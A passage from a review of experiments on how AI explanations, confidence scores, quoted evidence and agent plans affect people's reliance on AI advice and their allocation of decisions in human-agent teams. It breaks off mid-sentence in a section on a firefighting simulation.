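The experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People overestimated how accurate the answers were when they read the model's default explanations. Longer explanations made them even more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The paper distinguishes two gaps between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence.

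Rewording can therefore give readers information that the default text leaves out, but only if the model is more accurate when it is more confident. These results show what people believe about an answer, not whether they act on it.

### Evidence beside the verdict

Warren and colleagues tested a different way of conveying doubt, in an experiment that also forms a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. They asked 208 people to assess claims from fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants either used the model's verdict or chose to do more research. They had five minutes per claim and could open the two documents the model had used.

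One group read an explanation of the verdict. A second read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The third saw only the verdict and percentage restated in a sentence. For the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, the verdict explanation quoted a document saying that a turbine on a good site could generate that much within three years. The uncertainty explanation listed phrases that had raised or lowered the model's certainty, and some participants found these lists hard to follow.

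| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. Participants in all three groups were much more likely to use correct verdicts than wrong ones, and they most often named the documents as a basis for their decisions. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim.

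Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence lets people judge a model's output well and may stop explanations from causing overreliance. That is plausible, but every participant had the documents, so the experiment did not compare people with and without them. Participants could also avoid a wrong verdict by choosing more research, without doing that research or working out the right answer.

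The explanations did reduce how much people read. Every document was opened by 83% of participants without an explanation, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. People who trusted the system more said they used its explanations more often (r = 0.26) and the documents less often (r = −0.29). A readable summary can save time, but a person who reads only the summary will miss its errors.

In this experiment, the certainty percentages influenced people but carried no information about accuracy. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, although the researchers had deliberately made the model right equally often at both levels.

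### Evidence instead of the verdict

A system can also gather evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this with showing people the AI's conclusions. They wanted to improve human oversight, meaning people's ability to check what AI systems produce.

The task was to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

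On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual online workers 75.1%, and a majority vote among several workers 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This divides decisions by confidence, but the researchers calculated the result from completed ratings, so no worker received a proposed division or could change one. They also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on other sentences.

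New groups of about 70 workers then judged the low-confidence sentences, and each group was shown different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows how often individual workers were right. The figure marked "about" is not in the paper but follows from its other figures.

| What workers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
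| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing workers the AI's full output helped the most on sentences the AI judged correctly and did the most harm on sentences it misjudged. Showing only the quotations helped less when the AI was right but did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The AI can reach a wrong verdict from good quotations, and a worker who sees only the quotations can still draw the right conclusion. This fits the argument that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer.

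The statistical evidence that quotations help is weaker than the table suggests. They were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, but the researchers compared nine forms with no assistance, and one of nine can easily appear significant by chance. The difference between 73.3% and 69.8% was not significant. In groups that could earn a bonus for accuracy, accuracy was again higher with quotations than with no assistance (72.4% to 68.9%), but this difference could also be due to chance. The evidence that wrong verdicts with reasons mislead people is much stronger. They misled people even when a bonus was available, although a bonus had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments.

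Which form is better also depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with quotations alone, the full output raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the full output would give higher accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right far less often than that on the low-confidence sentences. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller forms of help outperformed quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident, but the AI alone did even better on those sentences.

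Practice changed the results again. By a later round, the workers' unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than no help. Practice may also have inflated the team's best result, 91.3% accuracy on the full set, which came from combining the AI with workers who saw quotations. Many of those workers had taken part before, but the researchers compared them with the less practised workers of the first round.

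### Plans shown before an agent acts

Some language-model agents book flights or pay bills as well as giving advice. Many first write a plan that describes what the agent intends to do, usually without explaining why.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulation and an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo to help with them. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

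The figures in the first two columns come from people who could only watch, while those in the last column come from people who could change both the plan and the actions.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Right result, watching only | Right result, with both kinds of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
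| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

Among all participants who could not edit the plans, about 87% on average trusted the sound plans, and about the same share trusted the flawed ones.

Some of that trust was well placed. The credit card plan still led to the right result 78% of the time, although He and colleagues counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. The currency plan is a clearer failure. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the second never happened. The tutorial had explained this limit, and the mistake was visible in the plan, but most people missed it.

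The agent's plan for the trip was sound, but while carrying it out the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Reading the plan would not have revealed this problem. People who could correct individual actions got the right result more often.

As an explanation, the plan did little to help people tell good work from bad. It did let them intervene, but while editing fixed a few of the currency plans, it damaged some of the sound ones and significantly reduced the success rate for the alarm task. People with both kinds of control got the right result 56% of the time over all six tasks, compared with 54% for those who only watched, and found the work more demanding. Since everyone saw a plan, the experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted the agent more or less without one.

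### Quiz teams that could silence their agents

Most of the people in these experiments were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced quiz players who wanted to win. They formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI agents from a pool of 16 for every game. The agents ran on models including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Players were given the agents' nicknames but no information about their abilities.

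In one part of the game, any player or agent could answer as soon as it was ready, but after a wrong answer the team could lose points and be shut out of the question. One agent interrupted a question with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team silenced it for the rest of the game. Teams had to decide whether to silence an agent before they knew its next answer, so they were deciding whether to delegate to it rather than whether to take its advice. An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team silenced it.

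Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing agents, and together those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9% of the decisions came at the best moment. Teams acted too late in 73% of cases, usually by a small margin, and too early in 18%, by almost ten questions on average. An explanation of which topics an agent could handle might have helped the teams, but the study did not test one.

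In the other part, the team agreed on an answer, then saw both agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time, and always picking the better of the two agents would have given 77.6%. The question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI had different weaknesses, so the design favoured teamwork.

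The teams seldom made reliance mistakes. Gor and colleagues report that players gave up a right answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time and failed to adopt an agent's right answer 3.9% of the time. The first figure is a share of all cases in which the players started out right, including those where the agents agreed with them. Schemmer and colleagues' measure counts only cases with wrong advice, so it would give a higher rate of overreliance.

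The mistakes were concentrated in cases where an agent supported the players' own error. When one of the two agents agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer in more than 10% of cases.

Teams seemed to rely less on the agents' explanations than on whether the agents agreed. One of the researchers watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for revising an answer. Teams cited agreement between agents for 54.8% of these decisions, their own knowledge for 35.0%, explanations for 4.4% and confidence scores for 2.2%. When they relied on the confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time, partly because different agents' scores were not comparable.

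Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of the explanations. Good understanding of the question and coherent reasoning were among the best signs that an answer was right. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the wording of the question. Pointing to specific evidence in the question was the only feature that ranked high both as a sign of a right answer and as a predictor of players' choices. In one case, an agent supported a team's answer with 95% confidence, but the team switched to another agent's answer, given with 80% confidence, because the second agent had cited the question's text. The new answer was right. The results about features are correlations, and easier questions may produce both better explanations and more right answers.

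### How the remedies compare

The experiments tested several ways to keep fluent explanations from misleading people. The table's percentages from Jain and colleagues show how often workers judged low-confidence sentences correctly, and those from Warren and colleagues show the share of verdicts that people used.

| Remedy | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | People accepted it more often | People accepted it less often |
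| Quotations without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No clear change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
| Explained uncertainty (Warren and colleagues) | No clear change (72.8% to 71.4%) | No clear change (35.5% to 32.1%) |
| Verdict with a confidence score (Jain and colleagues) | More accurate than without help | Less accurate than without help |
| Opposing arguments (Jain and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change |
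| No explanation at all (Kim and colleagues) | People accepted it less often | People accepted it less often |

Sources and quotations have worked best in experiments, and both give people something to check other than the model's own words. Many decisions, such as where to place a patient, have no comparable material to quote.

Opposing arguments neither misled workers nor helped them. Workers saw one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly below the 67.3% of workers without help. Together, the two arguments were twice as long as any other form of assistance, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many workers ignored them. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue both sides, so a model trained to do so might help more.

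The direct evidence on shortening text is about confidence, which rose with length. Omitting the explanation altogether, an extreme form of shortening, reduced reliance on both good and bad answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' experiment were shorter than the full output but also lacked a verdict, so their advantage is weak evidence about the effect of length.

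### Stronger models

The models in these studies range from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1, all well behind the leading models of 2026. Some of the findings depend on weaknesses that newer models may not share. People can use contradictions as a warning only as long as models contradict themselves. A stronger agent might not have put two transactions into one step or chosen the wrong itinerary so often. The online workers could add to the AI's accuracy only because they did better than it on the cases where it was least confident, and a better model would leave fewer cases where people do better.

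Findings about readers are more likely to last. A stronger model would not make people less impressed by long, fluent text, and its mistakes may be harder to notice. If it were right more than about 74% of the time even on its least confident cases, showing its reasoning and verdicts could make people more accurate on average than showing quotations alone, but it might also lead them to accept more of the model's remaining mistakes.

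## Experiments on explaining agents in simulated team tasks

In most experiments on advice, people judge one case after another and seldom see the results of their answers. In a team simulation, a person and an agent share a mission, usually with a time limit, and work together long enough for the person to see the results of the agent's behaviour. If a robot reports that a building is safe and there is a gunman inside, the person finds out at once and remembers the error at the next building, so she can judge the agent by its record as well as by its explanations.

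In their review of human-agent teaming, Wang and colleagues count one person and one fairly autonomous agent as a team, but not a person using a tool with some AI in it. In most of the simulations below, however, the agent's main job is to give advice, and the person decides whether to act on it.

### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested explanations in an online game where a person and a robot search a foreign town. Each mission covers eight buildings. The robot scans each building first, using a camera, a microphone and a sensor for chemical and similar weapons, and reports whether it thinks the building is safe. The person then decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear takes 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it is fatal, and the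 team has to search the whole town again.

The robot chooses its report using a partially observable Markov decision problem, a mathematical model for making decisions when some facts are hidden. It estimates the probability that the building is dangerous and updates that estimate after each sensor reading, allowing for how often the sensor is wrong. It then works out the likely results of reporting "safe" or "dangerous" and picks the better report, given how much weight its designers put on the teammate's health and on time.

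Suppose that half of all buildings contain gunmen, and that the camera misses them 30% of the time but never raises a false alarm. If the camera shows nobody, the probability of gunmen falls from 0.5 to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.5), or 0.23. Suppose also that a death delays the team by ten minutes. Going in without gear then adds 2.3 minutes on average, while the gear adds one minute, so the robot should report danger even though the building is probably safe.

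The program stores each of these quantities, so sentence templates can turn any of them into an explanation. Wang and colleagues wrote templates for the robot's confidence, what its sensors picked up, how often a sensor fails, the chance of injury, and what the teammate stands to gain or lose. The explanations are faithful by design because they report the numbers used in the decision, but they would still mislead people if the robot overestimated how reliable its sensors are.

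The experiment used two of these templates. One added the robot's confidence as a percentage, and the other listed what each sensor had or had not detected. The researchers recruited 160 online workers and analysed data from 140. Each worker completed three missions with one of six robots. Three of the robots were always right, while the other three had a faulty camera that missed gunmen. As a result, about 17% of the faulty robots' reports were wrong, always by calling a dangerous building safe. In the table, trust is the average rating of the robot's ability on a scale from 1 to 7.

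| Robot | Explanation | Trust | Followed the robot | Right decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty camera | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty camera | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty camera | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Always right | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Always right | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
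| Always right | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

With the faulty robot, both explanations significantly increased trust, correct decisions and completed missions. They did not significantly change compliance, the share of decisions that matched the robot's report. With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference on any measure, though a study with groups of 21 to 30 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

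The steady compliance figure conceals a large change in behaviour. The share of reports people followed and the share of decisions they got right can differ only because of the wrong reports. If *w* is the share of wrong reports that people followed, then:

share followed − share right = 0.167 × (2*w* − 1)

Without explanations, people followed about 57% of the wrong reports and 78% of the right ones. With confidence percentages, they followed about 28% of the wrong reports and 96% of the right ones, and with sensor readings, about 34% and 91%. These are rough estimates, because a death sent the team back to buildings it had already searched, which would have shifted the error rate. But the changes are large, and with both types of explanation, people followed fewer wrong reports and more right ones. In many of the experiments on advice, by contrast, explanations made people accept more advice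 whether it was right or wrong.

The explanations helped because they contained a clue to the robot's mistakes. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up an unfriendly conversation. This conflict lowered the robot's confidence and also appeared in the list of sensor readings. People could learn a rule, such as ignoring any report below 75% confidence, and test it each time they entered a building.

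It is less clear that people ended up with the right amount of trust. They rated the faulty robot that gave confidence percentages almost as highly as the perfect one (6.15 against 6.18). Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty robot deserved this rating because its explanations made it more useful, and the mission completion results support them. But the questions were about the robot's ability, and the explanations had not improved its camera.

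People who saw only a percentage also felt that they understood how the robot made decisions. But the percentage contains no information about the robot's sensors, so they could not have worked out that the camera needed repair. People also could not tell from either explanation whether the robot's designers had put speed above its teammate's safety, because that preference is in the weights, which both explanations leave out.

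### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a more general list of what an agent should show its teammate. They started from a theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around her, understands what it means, and predicts what will happen next. Their model has three levels of information about the agent:

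- **Level 1, what it is doing:** its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- **Level 2, why:** its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3, what it expects:** the likely outcomes, the chance of success, and how uncertain these predictions are.

Feature contributions belong to level 2 and consequence explanations to level 3. An agent need not present every level. Chen and colleagues think that the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough when time is short, without the reasoning.

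Chen and colleagues also argue that more transparency should not always produce more trust, because showing people how an unreliable agent works ought to make them trust it less. Contrary to this prediction, the scouting robot's explanations raised trust in its faulty version. Chen and colleagues were thinking of information that reveals how unreliable an agent is overall, whereas the robot's explanations also helped people get good results from it.

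Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the three levels with students who gave orders to a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added predictions and their uncertainty.

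The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions. Performance and trust rose with each level, but workload and response time did not.

This task suits explanations well because the person knows something the agent has not considered, and seeing its reasoning may show her what is missing. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes that used the model, makes this argument with the example of an agent that plans around three constraints when the operator knows that one no longer matters. She can tell the agent to ignore that constraint, but only if the display shows that it was part of the plan. The review also reports that Mercado and colleagues' participants were best at accepting right plans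 and rejecting wrong ones when they saw all three levels.

Stowers and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a different display that showed uncertainty separately from the other predictions. Performance was again best with the most information, and workload did not rise, but people took significantly longer to respond. The new display put most of the information below the map, as text and a sliding scale, which may have taken longer to read than the first version, where much of it was shown on the map through the appearance of the vehicles.

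Information about uncertainty was less helpful in an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, which the same review covers. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They understood the robot's reasoning better, predicted its next state better and trusted it more when the display added the robot's predictions to its reasons. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

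The difference may lie in people's tasks. Participants in the planning studies had to decide whether to accept a plan, so knowing that the agent was unsure could change their answer, while the people following the supply robot mainly had to know what it was doing. Even where information about uncertainty helps, people may not enjoy reading it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a vehicle-management display, usability seemed to fall when the display included uncertainty, although performance rose.

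### The cost of one more detail

Explanations have drawbacks besides longer response times. Wright and colleagues studied RoboLeader, an agent that helps one person guide a convoy of robotic vehicles and recommends route changes. Participants had several other tasks to do at the same time, which made it tempting to accept whatever RoboLeader recommended. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes two experiments, each with three kinds of message. The shortest contained only the recommendation to change route, the next added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the longest also included the age of the information, such as one hour.

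In the first experiment, participants knew about the original route but not the proposed one. The agent's reason for its proposal made them less complacent and better at choosing routes, without making the work feel harder. When the agent also gave the age of the information, participants did about as badly as those who had received no reason.

Difficulty interpreting the extra detail probably explains the result, since the detail was only a few words long and took little time to read. An hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog has cleared or thickened, and a busy person may give up on working out which and accept the recommendation.

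Trust was higher in both of the groups that performed worse. A designer who had only measured trust would have chosen the wrong message.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes on the screen. They could compare the routes themselves, so RoboLeader's reasons no longer helped much. The reasons also seemed to harm people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Similarly, in the experiments on advice, explanations saved people no effort on small mazes.

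These experiments don't show that transparency adds a fixed amount of time or work. Mercado and colleagues found that it added neither time nor workload, while Stowers and colleagues found that it added time. The reasoning behind the 2014 model was that more information means more reading and so more work. Chen and colleagues suggested offsetting this by having the agent do some of the mental arithmetic, such as calculating the chance that a plan will succeed. An explanation that replaces a calculation may leave the person with less to do even though there is more on the screen.

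### An agent that explains how far it trusts the person

Guan (2024), in the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork*, studied an agent that explained itself, like the earlier agents, but also explained its trust in its human teammate. This trust is a number from 0 to 1 that the agent uses to decide how much to involve the person.

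A person and the agent had seven minutes to rescue eight victims from damaged buildings. Either could carry a mildly injured victim (3 points) alone, but carrying a critically injured one (6 points) required both of them. The agent's trust in the person started at 0.7. It rose by 0.05 when the person answered a request for help within 15 seconds and by 0.1 when they correctly reported where a victim or obstacle was. It fell by 0.1 when they answered late, ignored a request or gave wrong information. Without new evidence, it drifted back towards 0.5.

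The number changed what the agent did:

| Trust | The agent's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | Works alone and asks for no help, even with tasks that need two |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Asks for help only with tasks that need two |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Also offers to share tasks it could do alone |
| Above 0.7 | Expects the person to help with both |

Leaving aside the drift, four ignored requests would take the agent from 0.7 to 0.3, and it would then stop asking for help. The maximum score was 36, so four of the eight victims must have been critically injured. Together they were worth 24 points, so an agent that stops asking for help puts two thirds of the points at risk.

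A small pilot study revealed a problem with these rules. When the agent's trust in beginners started at 0.5, it dropped after they missed a few requests, and the agent then made so few requests that they had little chance to win the trust back. An agent that underestimates a doctor and sends her few cases creates the same problem. Guan raised the starting value to leave room for early mistakes.

In the main experiment, half of the 40 participants received messages that explained the agent's behaviour in terms of its trust, for example that it would carry on searching because its trust value was low. The other half received messages about the situation and their options. Guan found no significant difference between the groups in their trust in the agent, their satisfaction with its explanations, or the team's score. People who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the agent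 more, but this correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

The result is only weak evidence that such explanations don't matter. Guan chose the sample size to detect a very large effect, 0.95 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a smaller but still useful one. The groups were also more alike than the design suggests, because both saw the agent's current trust value in the message about a late reply.

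The explanations may even have lowered the agent's trust in the people who read them. One request for help with an obstacle was 47 words long with the trust explanation and 33 without it. At four words a second, reading it would take about 12 seconds instead of 8, and the agent expected an answer within 15 seconds of the message appearing. A person who read the explanation carefully could therefore answer late and lose some of the agent's trust. Players would have learned to skim the repeated phrases, but any time they spent reading still left them less time to answer. Most participants also played over a remote connection, and any lag would have delayed their answers further.

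### Before, during or after the action

None of these experiments gave people the same explanation at different moments, so the evidence on timing is indirect.

An explanation given before the mission can describe an agent's general weaknesses but can't identify a particular mistake. Wang and colleagues make this distinction when comparing their experiment with an earlier one by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people received an explanation before they started working with an automated aid. That explanation wasn't designed to help people judge individual recommendations, and Wang and colleagues considered it more or less an excuse for later errors. In their own experiment, the robot explained each report just before the player had to act on it, when a low confidence percentage could still save the player's life in the game.

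An explanation given after a decision can't affect that decision, but it can affect the next one. When Guan's agent lowered its trust in a person because of a late reply, its message gave the reason, so the person could answer faster next time. But the middle of a seven-minute rescue is a bad time to read such a message. The explanation could wait until the mission is over, unless the lesson matters within the same mission.

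The timing of an explanation should therefore depend on what the person can still do. A clue that a particular recommendation may be wrong has to arrive with it and be short enough to use. An explanation of how a sensor works can come earlier, during training, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

### What people see the agent do

In the scouting experiment, the robot's behaviour alone had a large effect on trust. Among people who received no explanations, trust averaged 6.39 for the robot that was always right and 4.31 for the one with the faulty camera. Explanations did not detectably increase trust in the robot that was always right, perhaps because nobody had a reason to question it. Guan's result is consistent with this. Both groups worked with an agent that followed the same rules, and explaining those rules made no detectable difference.

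Explanations raised trust in the faulty robot by about 1.8 points, nearly as much as a perfect record did, so behaviour may not always outweigh explanation. But people given explanations also died less often and completed almost all their missions, and they rated their trust after seeing how each mission ended. Some of the increase may therefore have come from succeeding with the robot rather than from understanding it. Researchers could separate the two effects by fixing the results in advance or by asking about trust before the result is known.

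Wang and colleagues cite work by Desai and colleagues, who found that an early drop in a robot's reliability lowers trust more than a later one. A good explanation may therefore help more after a first mistake than after a later one, although none of these studies tested that.

The seriousness of a mistake's consequences also affects how people respond to what they see. In a study by Salem and colleagues, also cited by Wang and colleagues, people went along with an incompetent robot when the consequences were fairly trivial. An online worker loses only a few minutes to a death in the scouting game. Real soldiers might stop listening to a robot altogether after it missed one gunman, whatever confidence it reported.

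Outside simulations, people may also join a team after the agent has built up a record. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes research suggesting that teammates should be able to see an AI system's history and general reliability. Participants who worked with the faulty robot that gave no explanations had no such history, and had to learn about its camera by entering buildings.

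## Experiments on explained allocation of decisions

Very few experiments have compared different explanations of the same proposed allocation. Most of the evidence comes from one firefighting simulation with 72 participants, with a little more from two student projects that used the same software. *Relative Effects of Positive and Negative Explanations on Satisfaction and Performance* (Lavender, Abuhaimed and Sen, 2023) also varied the explanation, but its agent divided sets of tasks between itself and an online worker rather than responsibility for decisions. The agent gave a positive explanation of the division, a negative one or none.

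Other experiments test allocation itself by varying who assigns the cases, or what people know about the assignment, and measuring how well people then decide. Most give no reasons for the allocation, but they show what a good allocation can achieve and how much a short message about it can change the results.

### Two agents and three explanations

Verhagen and colleagues asked each participant to supervise two agents, one after the other, in two simulated office fires. One was the cautious agent described earlier, which hands over decisions with a moral sensitivity above 3.5, and the other was the more autonomous agent, which hands over those above 5.0. Participants could reallocate any decision. The team had up to 15 minutes in each fire to search 14 offices and rescue the victims.

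Whenever an agent allocated a decision, it displayed the situation, the options, the allocation and the sensitivity score. One group of participants saw only this information, a second also saw a chart of feature contributions, and a third also saw a list of consequences. Because every group saw the score behind each allocation, the experiment compares two fuller explanations with a minimal one and does not test the effect of giving no explanation.

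| Measure | Effect of the explanation | Effect of the agent's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Allocations left unchanged | Fewest with consequences | Fewer with the more autonomous agent |
| Stated agreement with the allocations | None detected | Lower with the more autonomous agent |
| Capacity trust | None detected | None detected |
| Moral trust | None detected | Lower with the more autonomous agent |
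| Meaningful human control | None detected | Lower with the more autonomous agent |
| Victims rescued | None detected | None detected |

People who saw consequences changed more allocations than people in the other two groups, mainly by taking decisions over from the agent. They did not report less agreement in the questionnaire, which asked whether they agreed with most of the allocations and felt comfortable with them. These results are compatible because a person can agree with most of an agent's allocations and still take over a few of the decisions assigned to it.

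Verhagen and colleagues preregistered their predictions that consequence explanations would lower trust in the more autonomous agent and increase meaningful human control. They found neither effect. They suggest that the agents' behaviour affected trust more than the explanations did, because both agents consistently followed the guidelines and rescued the victims.

The autonomy threshold also had a larger effect than the explanation on the share of allocations people left unchanged (effect sizes of 0.63 and 0.34). But the more autonomous agent kept more of the sensitive decisions, so people had more reason to step in, whatever they thought of it. Moral trust averaged 5.81 out of 7 for the cautious agent and 5.44 for the more autonomous one.

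The rescue results are uninformative because they would probably not have shown an improvement in people's decisions even if the explanations had produced one. The researchers had tuned the task so that people could finish it, and most participants rescued every victim. Firefighters also turned back by themselves when conditions were too dangerous, so reckless orders did not get anyone killed.

The explanations had a real but small effect on takeovers. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.086 between the type of explanation and what participants did with an allocation. The published statistics imply that this covers about 1,900 allocations, or 26 per participant. The test treats all of them as independent, but a few participants who constantly took over decisions could account for much of the difference. A second analysis avoided this problem by using one rate per participant,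 and it also found an effect of the explanations at the 5% level.

### Whether takeovers show responsibility

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people take more moral responsibility when agents explain potential consequences. Their best evidence is that, with the more autonomous agent, people who saw consequences took over a larger share of decisions once the sensitivity score passed 4.1, while the share stayed flat in the other two groups. If seeing consequences had simply made people nervous, takeovers should have risen at every level of sensitivity.

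That pattern comes from a graph that sorts the decisions into small groups, averaging 25 decisions each, with as few as 12 in some. Sensitivity also varies with the kind of decision. For example, the choice between searching and firefighting always scores above 4.1 while the number of people inside is unknown. One strikingly worded list for one kind of decision could therefore have produced part of the rise.

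Takeovers also became somewhat more common with the cautious agent, which kept only decisions that scored 3.5 or less. By the study's standard, every takeover from that agent is inefficient. In signal detection terms, the consequence lists seem to have produced both more hits and more false alarms. The graph suggests that people became somewhat better at recognising moral decisions, which should produce more hits without more false alarms, and also somewhat keener to decide, which will produce more of both.

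The researchers also interviewed 22 participants about their reasons for taking decisions over:

| Reason for taking over | Nothing added | Feature contributions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control and responsibility | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| The agent's capability and alignment | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Task performance and safety | 2 | 2 | 0 |

People mentioned responsibility only when they had a fuller explanation, which supports the researchers' reading. But they mentioned it almost as often when they saw feature contributions, which did not lead to more takeovers. Half of the reasons in the consequences group were doubts about the agent. A person can sensibly take over a decision because the agent seems likely to get it wrong, without feeling any more responsible than before.

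As a more direct measure, participants rated after each fire how morally responsible they held themselves and the agent for bad outcomes. Verhagen and colleagues report these ratings only as part of a combined control score, so it is unclear whether consequence lists made people feel more responsible. They also did not assess the decisions people made after taking over, though someone who takes over a rescue and then chooses at random has accepted responsibility only formally.

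The experiment supports the claim that a list of outcomes makes people somewhat more willing to decide for themselves, perhaps especially when the stakes are high. That is useful if an agent keeps too many decisions for itself, but if it keeps about the right number, the lists would add to people's workload without a clear benefit.

The finding is also specific to these lists. Another writer might have described a victim's death more bluntly or left out the danger to firefighters, which could have changed how often people intervened. The experiment also does not show how people would respond to consequences that an agent itself had predicted.

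### The decisions that people left to the agent

The more autonomous agent kept decisions up to a threshold of 5.0, although the comfort ratings had put the appropriate threshold at 4.2. Participants should therefore have taken over the decisions in between, but on average they did so in only 27% of cases. They differed greatly in how often they stepped in, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

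Verhagen and colleagues see this as a sign that people struggled to act on the responsibility they had assumed. Some of them may instead have disagreed with the standard. A participant who was happy to let an agent decide at 4.8 was following her own values when she left such a decision alone. Moving the threshold of 4.2 would change the 27% and part of the control score, but not the finding that people took over more decisions when they saw consequences, because that finding does not depend on a threshold for correct behaviour.

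Many participants also failed to notice how the agents differed. The cautious agent gave people 70.62% of the decisions and the more autonomous one gave them 18.58%, yet only 38 of the 72 participants (52.78%) reported a difference. Of those 38, 22 preferred the cautious agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one, and 5 had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues take this as evidence that people want more involvement. The ratings of moral trust and agreement support this interpretation, but fewer than a third of all participants said they preferred the cautious agent.

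Each explanation covered only one decision, so participants had to keep track of how many decisions each agent kept while they were busy with a fire. This could have made the two agents hard to tell apart, even though one handed over almost four times as many decisions as the other. It would also have made it hard for participants to object to how much an agent was keeping. A running count of the decisions the agent had kept might have helped more than extra detail about each one, though the experiment did not test this.

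The control score points to the same weakness. It has five parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

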